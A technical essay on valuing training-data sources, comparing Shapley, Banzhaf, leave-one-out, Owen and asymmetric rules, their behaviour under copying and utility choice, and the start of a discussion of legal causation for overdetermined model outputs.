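- Linearity: if the utility is the sum of two measures, such as revenue from two products, each source's share is the sum of its shares under the two measures.

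Symmetry affects copies most directly. A, B and C add the same amount to every selection, so they must get equal shares, even if A wrote the text and the others copied it. The formula takes only utilities as input, so provenance cannot affect the result.

### The shares of A, B, C and D

The four sources have 24 possible orderings. Whichever of A, B and C comes first adds 60, and the other two add nothing. Each of the three comes before the other two in eight orderings, so its Shapley value is 60 × 8/24 = 20. D adds 40 in every ordering, so its Shapley value is 40.

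The Banzhaf value is a source's average contribution over all selections of the other sources, equally weighted, rather than over orderings. A adds 60 to two of the eight selections, so its Banzhaf value is 15, the same as its average effect in random halves of the sources. D's value is again 40.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Banzhaf | 15 | 15 | 15 | 40 | 85 |
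| Shapley | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

All three rules average the same marginal contributions and differ only in the weights. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the selection that already contains every other source, where A adds nothing. Banzhaf gives each of the eight selections a weight of 1/8. Shapley gives the empty selection a weight of 1/4 and the selection containing only D a weight of 1/12, so the two selections to which A adds something have a combined weight of 1/3. D gets the same credit under all three rules because it adds the same amount to every selection.

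Banzhaf and leave-one-out satisfy every axiom except efficiency, which is why their values don't add up to 100. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, mention the common fix of scaling the Banzhaf values to add up to the total. In the example, this gives A, B and C about 17.6 each and D 47.1. Compared with the Shapley value, the scaled values therefore shift credit from the shared fact to the unique one, and the shift grows with the number of copies. If ten sources carried the shared fact, each would have a Banzhaf value of about 0.12, and D would get 97 of the 100 points after scaling. The Shapley value would still give the ten sources 6 each and D 40.

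Zhang and colleagues show the contrast with leave-one-out on a small artificial dataset, using a classifier that labels a point by a vote among its five nearest examples. For two test points, only three training examples had non-zero leave-one-out values. After they duplicated every example, all the leave-one-out values were zero, while most of the non-zero Shapley and Banzhaf values remained non-zero. They also added randomly labelled examples far from the test points. These examples had Banzhaf values of zero but non-zero Shapley values, and the original data's total Shapley value fell by more than 25%. This happened because the Shapley value gives heavy weight to very small selections, in which even a distant example can decide the vote.

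### What a share of 20 means

A's share of 20 comes from a rule for dividing 100 points and does not predict what would happen if A left. Utility would stay at 100, and the shares of B and C would rise to 30 each. If A and B both left, utility would still be 100, although their shares had added up to 40.

Sources can also get the same share when every one of them is needed. Suppose three sources each hold a third of an instruction manual, and the model gains 60 only if it has all three parts. By the jigsaw argument, each source again gets 20. But removing any one of them would eliminate the full gain of 60, whereas removing A in the earlier example has no effect. The Banzhaf value doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since it is 15 in both. A developer deciding which licence to renew therefore needs to know the effect of removing each source as well as its share.

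Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) state in *From Fairness to Truthfulness* that a leave-one-out payment is generally smaller than a Shapley payment when sources are substitutes, like A, B and C, and larger when they are complements, like the parts of the manual. Leave-one-out measures what a source adds when it joins last, while Shapley averages what it adds at every position in the sequence. A source adds least in last place if the others are substitutes for it, and most if they are complements.

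Fan and colleagues state the condition for substitutes as subadditivity, where combined data are worth no more than the sum of the parts. This condition is slightly too weak. If each of three sources is worth 1 alone, any two together are worth 1, and all three are worth 2, the utility is subadditive, but each source has a leave-one-out effect of 1 and a Shapley value of 2/3. The leave-one-out effect never exceeds the Shapley value when every source's marginal contribution shrinks or stays the same as others join.

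### Estimating the values by retraining

Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019), using a trained model's performance as the utility. An exact calculation requires measuring that performance for every subset of the sources, which means 16 subsets for four sources and more than a billion for thirty.

Their estimation method, truncated Monte Carlo, samples orderings of the sources at random. For each ordering, it adds the sources one by one, retrains the model after each addition and credits the change in performance to the source just added. Once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full data, it stops and counts the remaining contributions as zero. A source's estimate is its average credit over the sampled orderings. With thirty sources and 256 orderings, this takes at most 7,680 training runs.

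Sampling is less reliable for heavily duplicated content. With three copies, A's credit is 60 in a third of orderings and zero in the rest, so 256 orderings give an estimate of 20 with a standard error of about 1.8. With a hundred copies, each copy's true credit is 0.6, and the standard error is about 0.4. Around eight of the hundred would never come first in 256 orderings and would get no credit, while others would get several times their true credit. The estimate therefore treats identical sources unequally, which the exact rule does not do. Scoring the copies as one unit avoids this problem, but another rule must then divide the credit among them.

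Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025) raise two further objections to retraining in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. Retraining measures a source's average contribution to a training procedure, while people usually want to know its contribution to the particular model that a developer has released. Settings such as the step size also normally depend on the amount of data, so it is unclear which to use for the small selections.

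### Valuing data during one training run

Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by dividing credit separately at each step of a single run. At each step, the utility of a subset of the training batch is how much the loss on a chosen test text would fall if the model updated on that subset alone. The method calculates each example's Shapley value for this one-step game. Because the Shapley value is linear, an example's values can be added up over all the steps to give its *In-Run Data Shapley* value.

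Even a batch of 16 has 65,536 selections, so the method approximates the change in loss with a formula. An example z gets a credit of

η gᵥ·g_z − (η²/2) g_zᵀ H G,

where η is the step size, gᵥ and g_z are the gradients of the test text and the example, H is the curvature of the test loss and G is the sum of all the gradients in the batch. The first-order version keeps only the first term, which measures whether the example pulls the parameters in a direction that helps with the test text. The second-order version includes the interaction with the rest of the batch.

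A model with one parameter θ shows how the two versions treat copies. Suppose θ starts at 0, the step size is 0.3, and the loss is ½(1 − θ)² for the test question and for each of two copies of an example.

| Position of the copies | Version | Credit, first copy | Credit, second copy | Sum | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same batch | First-order | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.420 |
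| Same batch | Second-order | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Successive batches | First-order | 0.300 | 0.147 | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Successive batches | Second-order | 0.255 | 0.125 | 0.380 | 0.380 |

When two copies fall in the same batch, the first-order version credits each as if the other were absent. The second-order version corrects this, and Wang and colleagues present that as one of its advantages. But the correction applies only to copies in the same batch. One of their runs used 20,000 batches of 16, so if the order was random, two given passages had roughly a one in 21,000 chance of sharing a batch.

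When copies are in different batches, the first gets most of the credit. The calculation at each step starts from the parameters the actual run had reached, so it doesn't measure how the second copy would have affected a model that had not seen the first. A Shapley value based on retraining would give the two copies 0.190 each. In-Run values describe a particular run reasonably well, but a source's credit depends on where a random shuffle put it. Adding the values of all the copies gives a more stable figure for the group.

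The first-order version slows training only slightly. In a test with GPT2-small, it processed 70.5 examples a second, compared with 76.2 for ordinary training and 34.4 for the second-order version.

### Paraphrased text and copyright

Wang and colleagues used the method to test whether a training passage contributes to text that does not repeat it. They took passages from the training data of a GPT-2 model and had GPT-4 write four kinds of related text, from partial copies to new texts on a similar topic. One original was a Wikipedia passage about a musician recruiting a new band, and its similar-topic text was a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz. They then ranked about 320,000 training passages by their contribution to predicting each new text. The table gives the average rank of the original.

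| New text | In-Run, second-order | Influence function | BM25 keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

For the similar-topic texts, keyword search no longer found the original, but In-Run Data Shapley still ranked it in the top 0.05%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the owners of training data deserve compensation even when a model's output does not resemble their work, and even when a developer filters out verbatim copies.

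The experiment supports the more modest claim that a passage can help a model predict text with different wording. A high rank does not show how large the contribution was, and most of the values were close to zero. GPT-4 wrote the story about the violinist, so the result concerns what helped GPT-2 predict the story, not what GPT-2 would draw on to write one. The researchers also did not remove the original to see whether other passages about musicians would have helped as much. The averages come from only three groups of texts.

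The scores themselves are also in doubt, because Wang and colleagues calculated credit as if the model had taken plain gradient steps. They actually trained their models with AdamW, a version of the common training method Adam, which rescales each parameter's step using a record of past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for Adam and repeats the paraphrase test with a smaller model and about 1,000 candidate passages. The plain-gradient formula ranked the original 166th on average even when the texts were partly identical, and 233rd when their topics were similar. The Adam formula ranked it 3rd and 69th. The Adam formula is also first-order, so it too fails to account for copies in the same batch.

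Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining under each method and found almost no correlation between the resulting values (0.06). Some of the disagreement may be noise, since such estimates vary between repetitions. But if much of it is real, a source's share depends partly on a technical choice unrelated to its content.

### How the choice of utility changes the shares

The axioms take the utility function as given, but someone has to choose its scale. In the four-source example, utility runs from 0 to 100. Suppose the developer squares each utility and divides by 100. Better models still score higher, and the full data are still worth 100, but A alone is now worth 36 and D alone 16. D adds 16 in the quarter of orderings where it comes first and 64 in the rest, so its Shapley value rises from 40 to 52, while A, B and C drop to 16 each. If the developer instead takes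 ten times the square root of each original utility, D gets about 33 and the others about 22 each.

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, measure this effect on real data. Semivalues are the family of rules that average marginal contributions with weights that depend on the size of the selection, including Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out. Diehl and Wilson varied three choices that leave the final model unchanged:

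- how to score selections too small to train a sensible model;
- whether to measure error as a mean square or as its square root;
- how heavily to penalise false alarms relative to missed cases.

The Shapley formula needs a utility for every selection of records, including those too small to train the model. Ordinary regression with 100 variables, for example, has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records. An analyst must therefore choose how to handle small selections, and could defensibly either simplify the model for them or treat them as worthless. Diehl and Wilson treated selections below a threshold as untrained and varied the threshold between zero and 10% of the dataset. In a credit dataset, the gap between a record's highest and lowest payout across these thresholds was typically about five times the average payout, and for some records it was as much as 15 times.

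They call the values gameable because a dishonest valuer could search for the utility that most favours a chosen group. Training the models takes most of the work, and the valuer can rescore the same models under each candidate utility, so the search adds little. The manipulation would be hard for an outsider to detect because each candidate would look reasonable on its own.

Changing the performance measure can shift rankings as much as payouts. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) valued the records in small training sets from eight public datasets, first using accuracy and then the F1 score, which ignores correctly identified negatives. It compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For Shapley values, the correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset but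 −0.47 on a credit dataset, where records that ranked high under one measure tended to rank low under the other. Banzhaf rankings usually changed less, with a correlation of 0.87 on the credit dataset, though on one dataset they changed more than Shapley rankings (0.40 against 0.67).

A, B and C supply the same content, so any utility based on the trained model gives them equal shares. Changing the utility can move credit between their fact and D's, but not from A to B. When sources are only partly alike, the choice of utility can also affect how credit is divided among them.

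### Fixing the utility or reporting a range

One response to these findings is to settle on a utility before anyone calculates a value. Tamine and colleagues point out that the task sometimes determines the utility. If a developer wants a particular balance between a model's helpfulness and harmlessness, that balance is the only sensible utility for judging which examples helped. Where the task leaves the choice open, Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties could agree on a utility, or that regulators could set standards for a field. They also see promise in estimated revenue, which is closer to the money the parties are dividing.

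Agreeing on a utility in advance prevents a valuer from picking one after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the choice neutral. D would argue for the squared scale and A for the square root, because both could predict the effect before training.

The other reply is to publish how much the values vary. Tamine and colleagues measure this robustness by treating the possible utilities as directions on a circle and calculating how far a direction can turn, on average, before a given number of pairs of examples swap places in the ranking. This adds little computation to the valuation. For the four sources, D ranges from 33 to 52 and A from 16 to 22 across the three scales above, so A's leave-one-out score of zero understates its share under all three. However, a range does not provide the single figure that a contract needs.

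### Splitting, merging and the Owen value

Shares also depend on what counts as one source. If the publishers of A and B merge and the developer treats them as one source, the shared fact has two carriers instead of three. The merged publisher and C then get 30 each, although A and B had 40 between them before the merger. Conversely, a publisher can raise its total by splitting its copies between two identities, which is a reason for the remedies against copying.

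A source can gain credit by splitting itself, even without any copying. Suppose two sources each hold half of a manual that is worth 60 only when complete. They get 30 each. If one of them registers its two chapters as separate sources, each of the three parts gets 20, so that source collects 40. Sources can also gain by merging. Suppose a model learns a fact worth 60 only after seeing it in two of three sources. Each source gets 20, but if two of them merge, the merged source is enough by itself, so it gets 60 and the third gets nothing.

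The Owen value deals with this by dividing credit first among groups and then within them. It averages over orderings that keep each group's members together, varying both the order of the groups and the order within each one. Bax proposes it for paying organisations that each contribute many records. In the four-source example, the grouping has these effects.

| Groups | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
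| No groups (Shapley) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| {A, B}; C; D | 15 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| {A, B, C}; D | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| {A, D}; B; C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In the second row, the group {A, B} comes before C in half the orderings and earns the 60 in those, so it gets 30 and its members get 15 each. The group would still get 30 if its copies belonged to one source or to fifty. A publisher therefore gains nothing by splitting its archive into more pieces, as long as all the pieces stay in its group.

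Grouping changes the split here only when it joins some of the copies and leaves others out. Grouping by owner, as in the second row, gives each independent source of the fact an equal share. Grouping by content, as in the third, gives each document an equal share, so a publisher with two of the three documents gets 40 of the 60. The Owen value works with any grouping, and choosing one means deciding whether a second copy from the same owner deserves extra credit.

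Grouping examples also reduces computation. In *From Points to Coalitions*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) sort examples into a hierarchy of clusters by similarity, estimate Shapley values for the clusters and divide each cluster's credit among the smaller clusters within it. They report valuation up to 100 times faster than with earlier methods. Each smaller cluster's share depends on what that cluster is worth by itself, so the result is not quite the Owen value. Their utility also includes a bonus for data that separate differently labelled examples, so the shares no longer divide only the model's performance. They also favour clusters of similar size, which could split a large set of copies between clusters that are then treated as independent when credit is divided.

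## Keeping copied data from earning extra credit

The Shapley value gives identical sources equal shares, so a contributor can collect several shares by submitting the same data several times. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) describes a market in which two sellers offer identical data and each get half the revenue. If one seller submits the same data again under a new name, the revenue is split three ways and that seller collects two thirds. The copy does not improve the model, so the extra money comes from the other seller.

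Researchers call this replication, and they call a payment rule replication-robust if no source can raise its total payment in this way.

### What one more copy is worth

In the four-source example, A, B and C each have a Shapley value of 20 for their shared fact. Suppose a copy of A, called A′, is added. Four entries now carry the fact, and each comes first among them in a quarter of the orderings, so each gets 15. A and A′ together get 30, up from 20 for A alone, while B and C each drop from 20 to 15. A second copy would raise A's combined total to 36, and a third would raise it to 40.

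D gains nothing by copying itself. Whichever of its two copies comes first adds 40 and the other adds nothing, so they get 20 each. D already had all the credit for its fact, so it can't take any from other sources. In general, if n sources each submit the same content once, an extra copy multiplies the copier's total by 2n/(n + 1). The factor is 1 for a unique source, 1.5 for three sources and 1.98 for a hundred. The proportional incentive to copy is therefore greatest for content that is already widespread, although the amounts are small. If a hundred sources shared the 60 points, each would get 0.6, and a source that added a copy would get 1.19.

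Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove a general version of this for data with diminishing returns, where a source adds no more after others have joined than it would have before. Each extra copy raises the copier's total Shapley value or leaves it unchanged, and the total approaches what the copier's data would be worth alone. That limit is 60 for A and 40 for D, and D has already reached it.

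Copying raises A's credit because, with more copies, one of them is more likely to join early, while the fact still adds something. A adds 60 to the empty selection, 20 on average to a selection of one other source, and nothing to larger selections. The Shapley value gives each of the four possible sizes a weight of 1/4, so A's credit is 20. After A copies itself, the weights for zero, one, two and three other sources become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so A and its copy together receive 30.

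When sources complement each other, a source earns less by coming early. Suppose again that three sources each hold a third of a manual that is worth 60 only when complete. A source that submits its part twice earns credit only if both copies come after the other two parts, so its total credit drops from 20 to 10.

These calculations assume that a copy leaves the model's utility unchanged. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, tested this with ten parties who each supplied 1,000 images of one handwritten digit. Adding one party's images to the training data up to 50 more times reduced overall accuracy only slightly, both for logistic regression and for a small neural network. The assumption is less accurate for language models, which often learn something from seeing a fact a second time.

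### Why an anonymous market cannot simply fix the shares

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market with anonymous sellers cannot be replication-robust if it also pays out all its revenue and pays identical data equally. The proof compares three markets:

- A and B offer identical data, so each must get half.
- A adds a copy under a false name. The three entries are identical, so each must get a third, and A collects two thirds.
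- A, B and C are three honest sellers of the same data, and each must get a third.

The operator cannot tell the last two markets apart. To keep A's total at one half in the second, it would have to pay the copy less than it would pay the honest seller C, without knowing which one it is paying. A remedy must therefore leave some money unspent, treat identical data unequally, or use information about who submitted the data and where it came from.

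### Discounting similar data

Agarwal and colleagues choose to leave money unspent. They reduce each source's Shapley value according to how much its data resemble everyone else's:

payment to i = φᵢ × exp(−λ Σ s(i, j)),

where φᵢ is the Shapley value, s(i, j) is a similarity between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over all the other sources. Identical data have a similarity of 1. With λ = ln 2, every exact match halves the payment. A source that submits c identical entries then has at most c/2^(c−1) times its original payment, which is never more than the original. The guarantee allows for a small error, because the method estimates the Shapley values from a sample of orderings.

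A, B and C each have two exact matches, so each payment falls from 20 to 5. If A adds a copy, every entry with the shared fact has three matches and gets 15/8, or about 1.9. A's two entries then get 3.75 in total, less than the 5 A gets without the copy.

However, A, B and C get only 5 points each even when no one has copied anything. Three journalists who reported the same hearing independently would lose three quarters of their credit, and 45 of the 100 points would go to no one. Agarwal and colleagues accept this as an incentive to supply unique data, but Ohrimenko and colleagues object that it penalises honest parties. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson add that a spiteful seller can still use copies to hurt others (*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, 2023). If A copies itself, it loses 1.25 points, but B and C lose more than 3 each.

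Paraphrased text creates a further problem, because the discount depends on measured similarity while the Shapley value depends on what the model learns. Suppose A's second entry is a paraphrase that teaches the fact equally well but has a measured similarity of only 0.3 to the other versions. Its payment is 15 × 2^(−0.9), or about 8.0, and A's original entry gets another 3.0, so A's total rises from 5 to 11. The guarantee covers only exact copies, so the discount would reward anyone who can reword a text enough to keep its measured similarity low.

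### Changing the weights

Han and colleagues look for rules that need no similarity measure. They show that, under diminishing returns, a rule is replication-robust if, for every size, copying never increases the combined weight on selections of that size or smaller. The Shapley value fails this test, as the shift from equal weights to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 shows.

The Banzhaf value passes this test. For A, the weights on selections of zero, one, two and three other sources are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and adding one copy leaves them unchanged. A's two entries get 7.5 each, so its total stays at 15. With k copies added, the total is (k + 1)/2^k times the original, which gives 11.25 for two copies and 7.5 for three. Leave-one-out also passes, but it would be a poor basis for payment because if D submitted a second copy, both copies would score zero and D would lose all 40 points.

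Han and colleagues also propose a *Robust Shapley value*, which keeps the Shapley formula but limits the weight on small selections. A selection containing fewer than about half of the other sources gets the weight of a half-sized selection instead of its usual weight. With four sources, the weight of the empty selection drops from 1/4 to 1/12. A then gets 60 × (1/12 + 1/12) = 10, and after one copy its total is 8.

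The table compares the rules before and after A submits one copy.

| Rule | A, B and C each, before | A's total, after | B and C each, after | Total paid, before | Total paid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 20 | 30 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Banzhaf | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 85 | 70 |
| Robust Shapley | 10 | 8 | 4 | 63.3 | 46.7 |
| Similarity discount | 5 | 3.75 | 1.9 | 55 | 47.5 |

The Robust Shapley value also reduces D's payment, even though D shares no content with any other source. D gets 33.3 instead of 40, and 30.7 after A is copied.

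Both of Han and colleagues' robust rules work for any number of copies, and the developer doesn't need to know who made them. They also limit the gain from altering copies slightly. If an altered copy is as useful as the original by itself but adds at most ε once another version is present, altering k copies can raise the copier's total by at most (k + 1)ε over what exact copies would earn. A paraphrase that teaches the model nothing new therefore gains almost nothing, however different its wording, which is an advantage over the similarity discount.

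Neither rule protects B and C. Under the Banzhaf value, A's copy halves their payments without reducing A's. Falconer and colleagues call the Banzhaf value strictly robust to a single copy, which is true of the copier's total payment but not of B's or C's.

### How rescaling brings the problem back

The Banzhaf values of the four sources add up to 85, which leaves 15 points unspent. A developer who has promised to distribute the whole budget might scale the values up so that they total 100. This is a problem because the scaling factor, though the same for every source, changes when someone submits a copy.

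| Copies A adds | A's Banzhaf total | Sum for all sources | A's share after rescaling | D's share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 85 | 17.6% | 47.1% |
| 1 | 15 | 70 | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 11.25 | 58.75 | 19.1% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 51.25 | 14.6% | 78.0% |

One copy leaves A's own value at 15 but lowers those of B and C, which raises A's share from 15 of 85 points to 15 of 70. Copying therefore benefits A once again, although A would lose more than it gained from a third copy. D does even better without making any copies.

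After rescaling, the Robust Shapley value also rewards copying, with one copy raising A's share from 15.8% to 17.1%. The similarity discount still penalises copying in this example, cutting A's share from 9.1% to 7.9%, but only because D receives much of the money. If A, B and C were the only sources, any of these rules would give A a third of the budget before copying and half of it afterwards, as Agarwal and colleagues' proof implies. A contract that uses one of these rules to discourage copying should therefore specify a use for the unspent money other than sharing it out in proportion to the scores. The developer could keep it or give it to a third party, but the sources would then not receive the full value of the model.

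### Requiring a task and a fee with every entry

Ohrimenko and colleagues keep the budget balanced by charging for each copy. Their market is for parties who both supply data and want a model, such as hospitals training a diagnostic system together. Everyone who submits data must also submit a task and pay for the joint model's improvement on that task, so a copier has to pay again for each false identity.

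When all parties have the same task, the market divides the money by Shapley value, but with a new utility:

v(S) = G(S) + Σ [G(S) − G(j)],

where G(S) is the performance of a model trained on the data of the parties in S, G(j) is the performance of a model trained on party j's data alone, and the sum runs over the members of S. The formula counts the value of the model itself and the improvement it brings to each member.

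Suppose A, B, C and D all want the joint model, which scores 100. A can reach 60 alone, so it pays the difference of 40. B and C also pay 40 each, and D pays 60. Of the 180 points collected, A gets back 28.9, for a net cost of 11.1, while D gets back 33.2 more than it paid. If A also enters a copy of its data, it pays 40 twice and receives the same model twice. It gets back 52.3 of the 80 it paid, so its net cost rises to 27.8.

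Copying fails here, but the proof that it always fails assumes complementary data, where each source adds at least as much to a larger collection as to a smaller one. Redundant sources add less to a larger collection. Ohrimenko and colleagues point out that the assumption is sufficient but not strictly necessary, as the example confirms. Without it, though, copying can succeed. If party P holds everything needed for a score of 100, and Q holds enough of the same material for 90, P needs no improvement and pays nothing, while Q pays 10, of which P receives 5.5. If P then enters a copy, the copy also pays nothing, and P's total rises to 6.7. The fee therefore doesn't stop a party from gaining by copying when its own data already suffice for the task.

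In an experiment with handwritten digits, one party supplied images of 0 and 8, and another supplied images of 2 and 8. The second party then entered up to four copies of itself. Its combined Shapley value rose with each copy when the utility was accuracy, but stayed equal to the first party's under the new utility.

The design also depends on every supplier wanting a model. A blogger whose posts were crawled has no task to submit and no reason to pay a fee.

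### Crediting only the inputs a model uses

The analytics market that Falconer and colleagues describe sells predictions based on features, the measurements a model takes as inputs. A wind farm might pay for recent readings from neighbouring farms to improve its forecast. Calculating Shapley values requires an estimate of how well the trained model would do if some readings were missing. The market makes this estimate by filling the gaps with plausible values and averaging the results.

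There are two ways to fill in the missing values. The *observational lift* draws them from their distribution given the readings that are present, p(missing | present), so a reading from one farm makes similar readings at its neighbours more likely. The *interventional lift* ignores the readings that are present and draws the missing values from their overall distribution, p(missing). Falconer and colleagues write the interventional distribution as p(missing | do(present)), where "do" means that someone sets the values instead of observing them, and argue that it equals p(missing) for the inputs of a trained model.

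The difference matters when one feature is a noisy copy of another. Suppose the trained model uses the clean feature and gives the noisy one a weight of zero. The observational lift still credits the copy, because its value gives an approximate value for the clean feature. The interventional lift gives the copy no credit, because changing an input with zero weight does not change the prediction. With the interventional lift, the original therefore keeps its credit and the market pays out all its revenue.

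Falconer and colleagues tested this on simulated hourly output from wind farms in South Carolina. One farm bought forecasts using data from six others, after the researchers removed two farms whose readings were redundant with the buyer's own. One seller then submitted four copies of its data. Under the observational lift, that seller's revenue rose and those of several others fell. Under the interventional lift, the copies did not change the seller's revenue. The similarity discount also made copying unprofitable, but it paid the seller much less even without copies, because neighbouring farms naturally have similar output.

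Falconer and colleagues' method can pay out everything and still resist copies, despite an apparent conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' proof, because they define a copy as the original plus independent noise. Their argument requires the noise to have a positive variance, which makes the copy a slightly worse predictor than the original and so makes the two distinguishable in training. An exact copy would predict equally well, and because their regression starts with the same assumptions about every feature, it would end up with the same weight as the original. In the market with two identical sellers, an exact copy would again bring the copier two thirds.

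Features that are correlated but not copied also cause problems. Filling in missing readings without regard to the others can produce combinations that never occur, such as a gale at one farm and still air at the next, and the model's behaviour on these is unknown. With few observations, correlation makes the weights unstable, which makes the payments unstable too. Falconer and colleagues show that this instability fades as data accumulate.

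The method cannot value A, B, C and D because they supply training documents rather than inputs to a finished model. A trained language model has no separate input for each document, so there is nothing to replace with a typical value.

### Valuing originals before copies

Asymmetric Data Shapley pays identical data unequally if records show that one version came from another. The original proposal, *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, sorts the data into ordered groups, with originals before anything made from them. It then averages marginal contributions only over orderings that respect the groups. For a unit u,

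value of u = average of [V(U ∪ P ∪ {u}) − V(U ∪ P)],

where U contains everything in earlier groups, P contains the members of u's own group that come before u, and the average runs over all orderings of that group. Each group as a whole receives exactly the utility it adds to the groups before it. A copy that adds nothing to its original therefore gets nothing, and the full budget still goes to the sources.

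In a duplication experiment, a data packager only copied an existing training set. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the packager's share grew with each additional copy. If copies have no effect on the model, a packager with nine copies would get nine tenths of the value, because the rule credits identical datasets equally. Under the asymmetric rule, the creators kept the full value of the original data, and the packager received only the change in performance that its copies caused.

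*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to whole production pipelines, including services such as label checking. It proposes building the groups from provenance links, processing logs, timestamps and similar records, and finalising those groups before anyone sees the resulting payments. The timing matters because a change in the records can reassign the entire value of a fact, as the following cases show.

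| What the records say | A | A′ | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about copying | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| A′ is a copy of A, while B and C are independent | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A′, B and C are all copies of A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| A, A′ and C are all copies of B | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

If the second row is correct, the result is close to ideal. A gains nothing from its copy, B and C lose nothing, and all 100 points reach the sources. But if someone enters the last row by mistake, A, the true author, gets nothing and a copier gets 60. The ordinary Shapley value would have given A something. A publication date alone is weak grounds for choosing a row. Where the evidence supports more than one grouping, Zheng and colleagues calculate how much the allocation could vary. A's allocation could be anything from 0 to 60.

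The order in which a developer uses data can also affect payment, even if nobody copied anyone. Zheng and colleagues describe two contributors who supply identical data at successive stages of training. The data add five units of utility at the first stage and one at the second, so the asymmetric rule pays the contributors five and one. If the second contributor's data would also have added five units had the first stage been skipped, the ordinary Shapley value would pay each contributor three. Zheng and colleagues defend the unequal payments as a record of what each contribution did in the actual pipeline. The contributor who receives one unit could reply that the developer chose the order. Even identical data can earn something under the asymmetric rule, as long as repetition still helps the model.

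### False identities and copies of other people's work

If the developer knows that A and A′ have the same owner, it doesn't need a provenance record. Using the Owen value, the developer puts both entries in one group, which comes before B and C in a third of the orderings. The group's total is 20, as it was before the copy, and each entry gets 10. But if A registers the copy as an unrelated source, E, the developer has no reason to group the two, and A again gets 30.

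Owners may also hide connections between sources that were once independent. A and B earn less as one source than as two, so a publisher that owns both has a reason to keep them on separate accounts. Checking bank details or company registers would catch some of these cases, but not those where a friend submits the copy and passes on the money.

A flat registration fee, a simple alternative for discouraging false identities, works poorly when many sources share the same content. If a hundred sources share 60 points, each earns 0.6, and registering an extra copy gains its owner 0.588. A fee large enough to remove that gain would take 98% of what each honest source earns.

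Even perfect identification would not stop someone from copying another source's work. Suppose E, a real person separate from A, copies A's text and submits it. The Shapley value gives E 15 points, taking 5 each from A, B and C. E would still get 7.5 under the unscaled Banzhaf value, 4 under the Robust Shapley value and about 1.9 under the similarity discount. All three can still be replication-robust, because that term refers to a source that copies itself and already has credit to lose. E starts with nothing, so any credit is a gain. Grouping by owner doesn't help either, because A and E are different owners. Asymmetric Data Shapley reduces E's credit to zero if the records show that E's text came from A.

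### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Protects against | Gives up | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity discount | Gains from exact copies of one's own data | Part of the budget, and fair pay for honest sources that agree | Similarity between every pair of sources |
| A task and a fee with every entry | Gains from copying when data are complementary | Suppliers who do not want a model, and the guarantee for redundant data | Each supplier's task, and how well its own data perform on it |
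| Banzhaf value, not rescaled | Gains from exact or slightly altered copies of one's own data, under diminishing returns | Part of the budget, and protection for other sources with the same content | The utility of many selections of sources |
| Robust Shapley value, not rescaled | The same gains as the Banzhaf value | More of the budget, including some of the credit for unique sources | The utility of many selections of sources |
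| Interventional lift | Gains and spiteful losses from noisy copies of model inputs | Protection against exact copies, and any use for training documents | The trained model and the distribution of its inputs |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley | Gains from documented copies, including copies of other people's work | Equal pay for identical data | Correct provenance for every copy |
| Owen value, grouped by owner | Gains from copies that an owner submits under its own name | Protection against false identities and copies of other people's work | The true owner of every source |

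## Deciding responsibility when several sources would each have been enough

A payment rule can give every source a share without anyone deciding whether any of them caused the model's behaviour, but a court usually has to decide, as does a developer investigating a fault. When a model repeats a false accusation, the sources that published it may be to blame, but when it recites a song, the songwriter is a source and the developer may have done wrong. In both cases, the usual test of causation fails when several sources would each have been enough to produce the behaviour.

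### The but-for test

Lawyers normally begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. For training data, the equivalent question is whether the model would have produced the same output without a given source, which is a yes-or-no version of the leave-one-out effect. Suppose A, B and C all contain the same false accusation. The model would still have repeated it without A, so by this test A did not cause the repetition. The same reasoning clears B and C, so by this test none of the sources caused it.

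Courts dealt with this kind of overdetermination long before AI. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The court accepted that a jury could hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. "Substantial" is vague, and legal scholars have looked for a more exact test.

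### Necessary to a sufficient set

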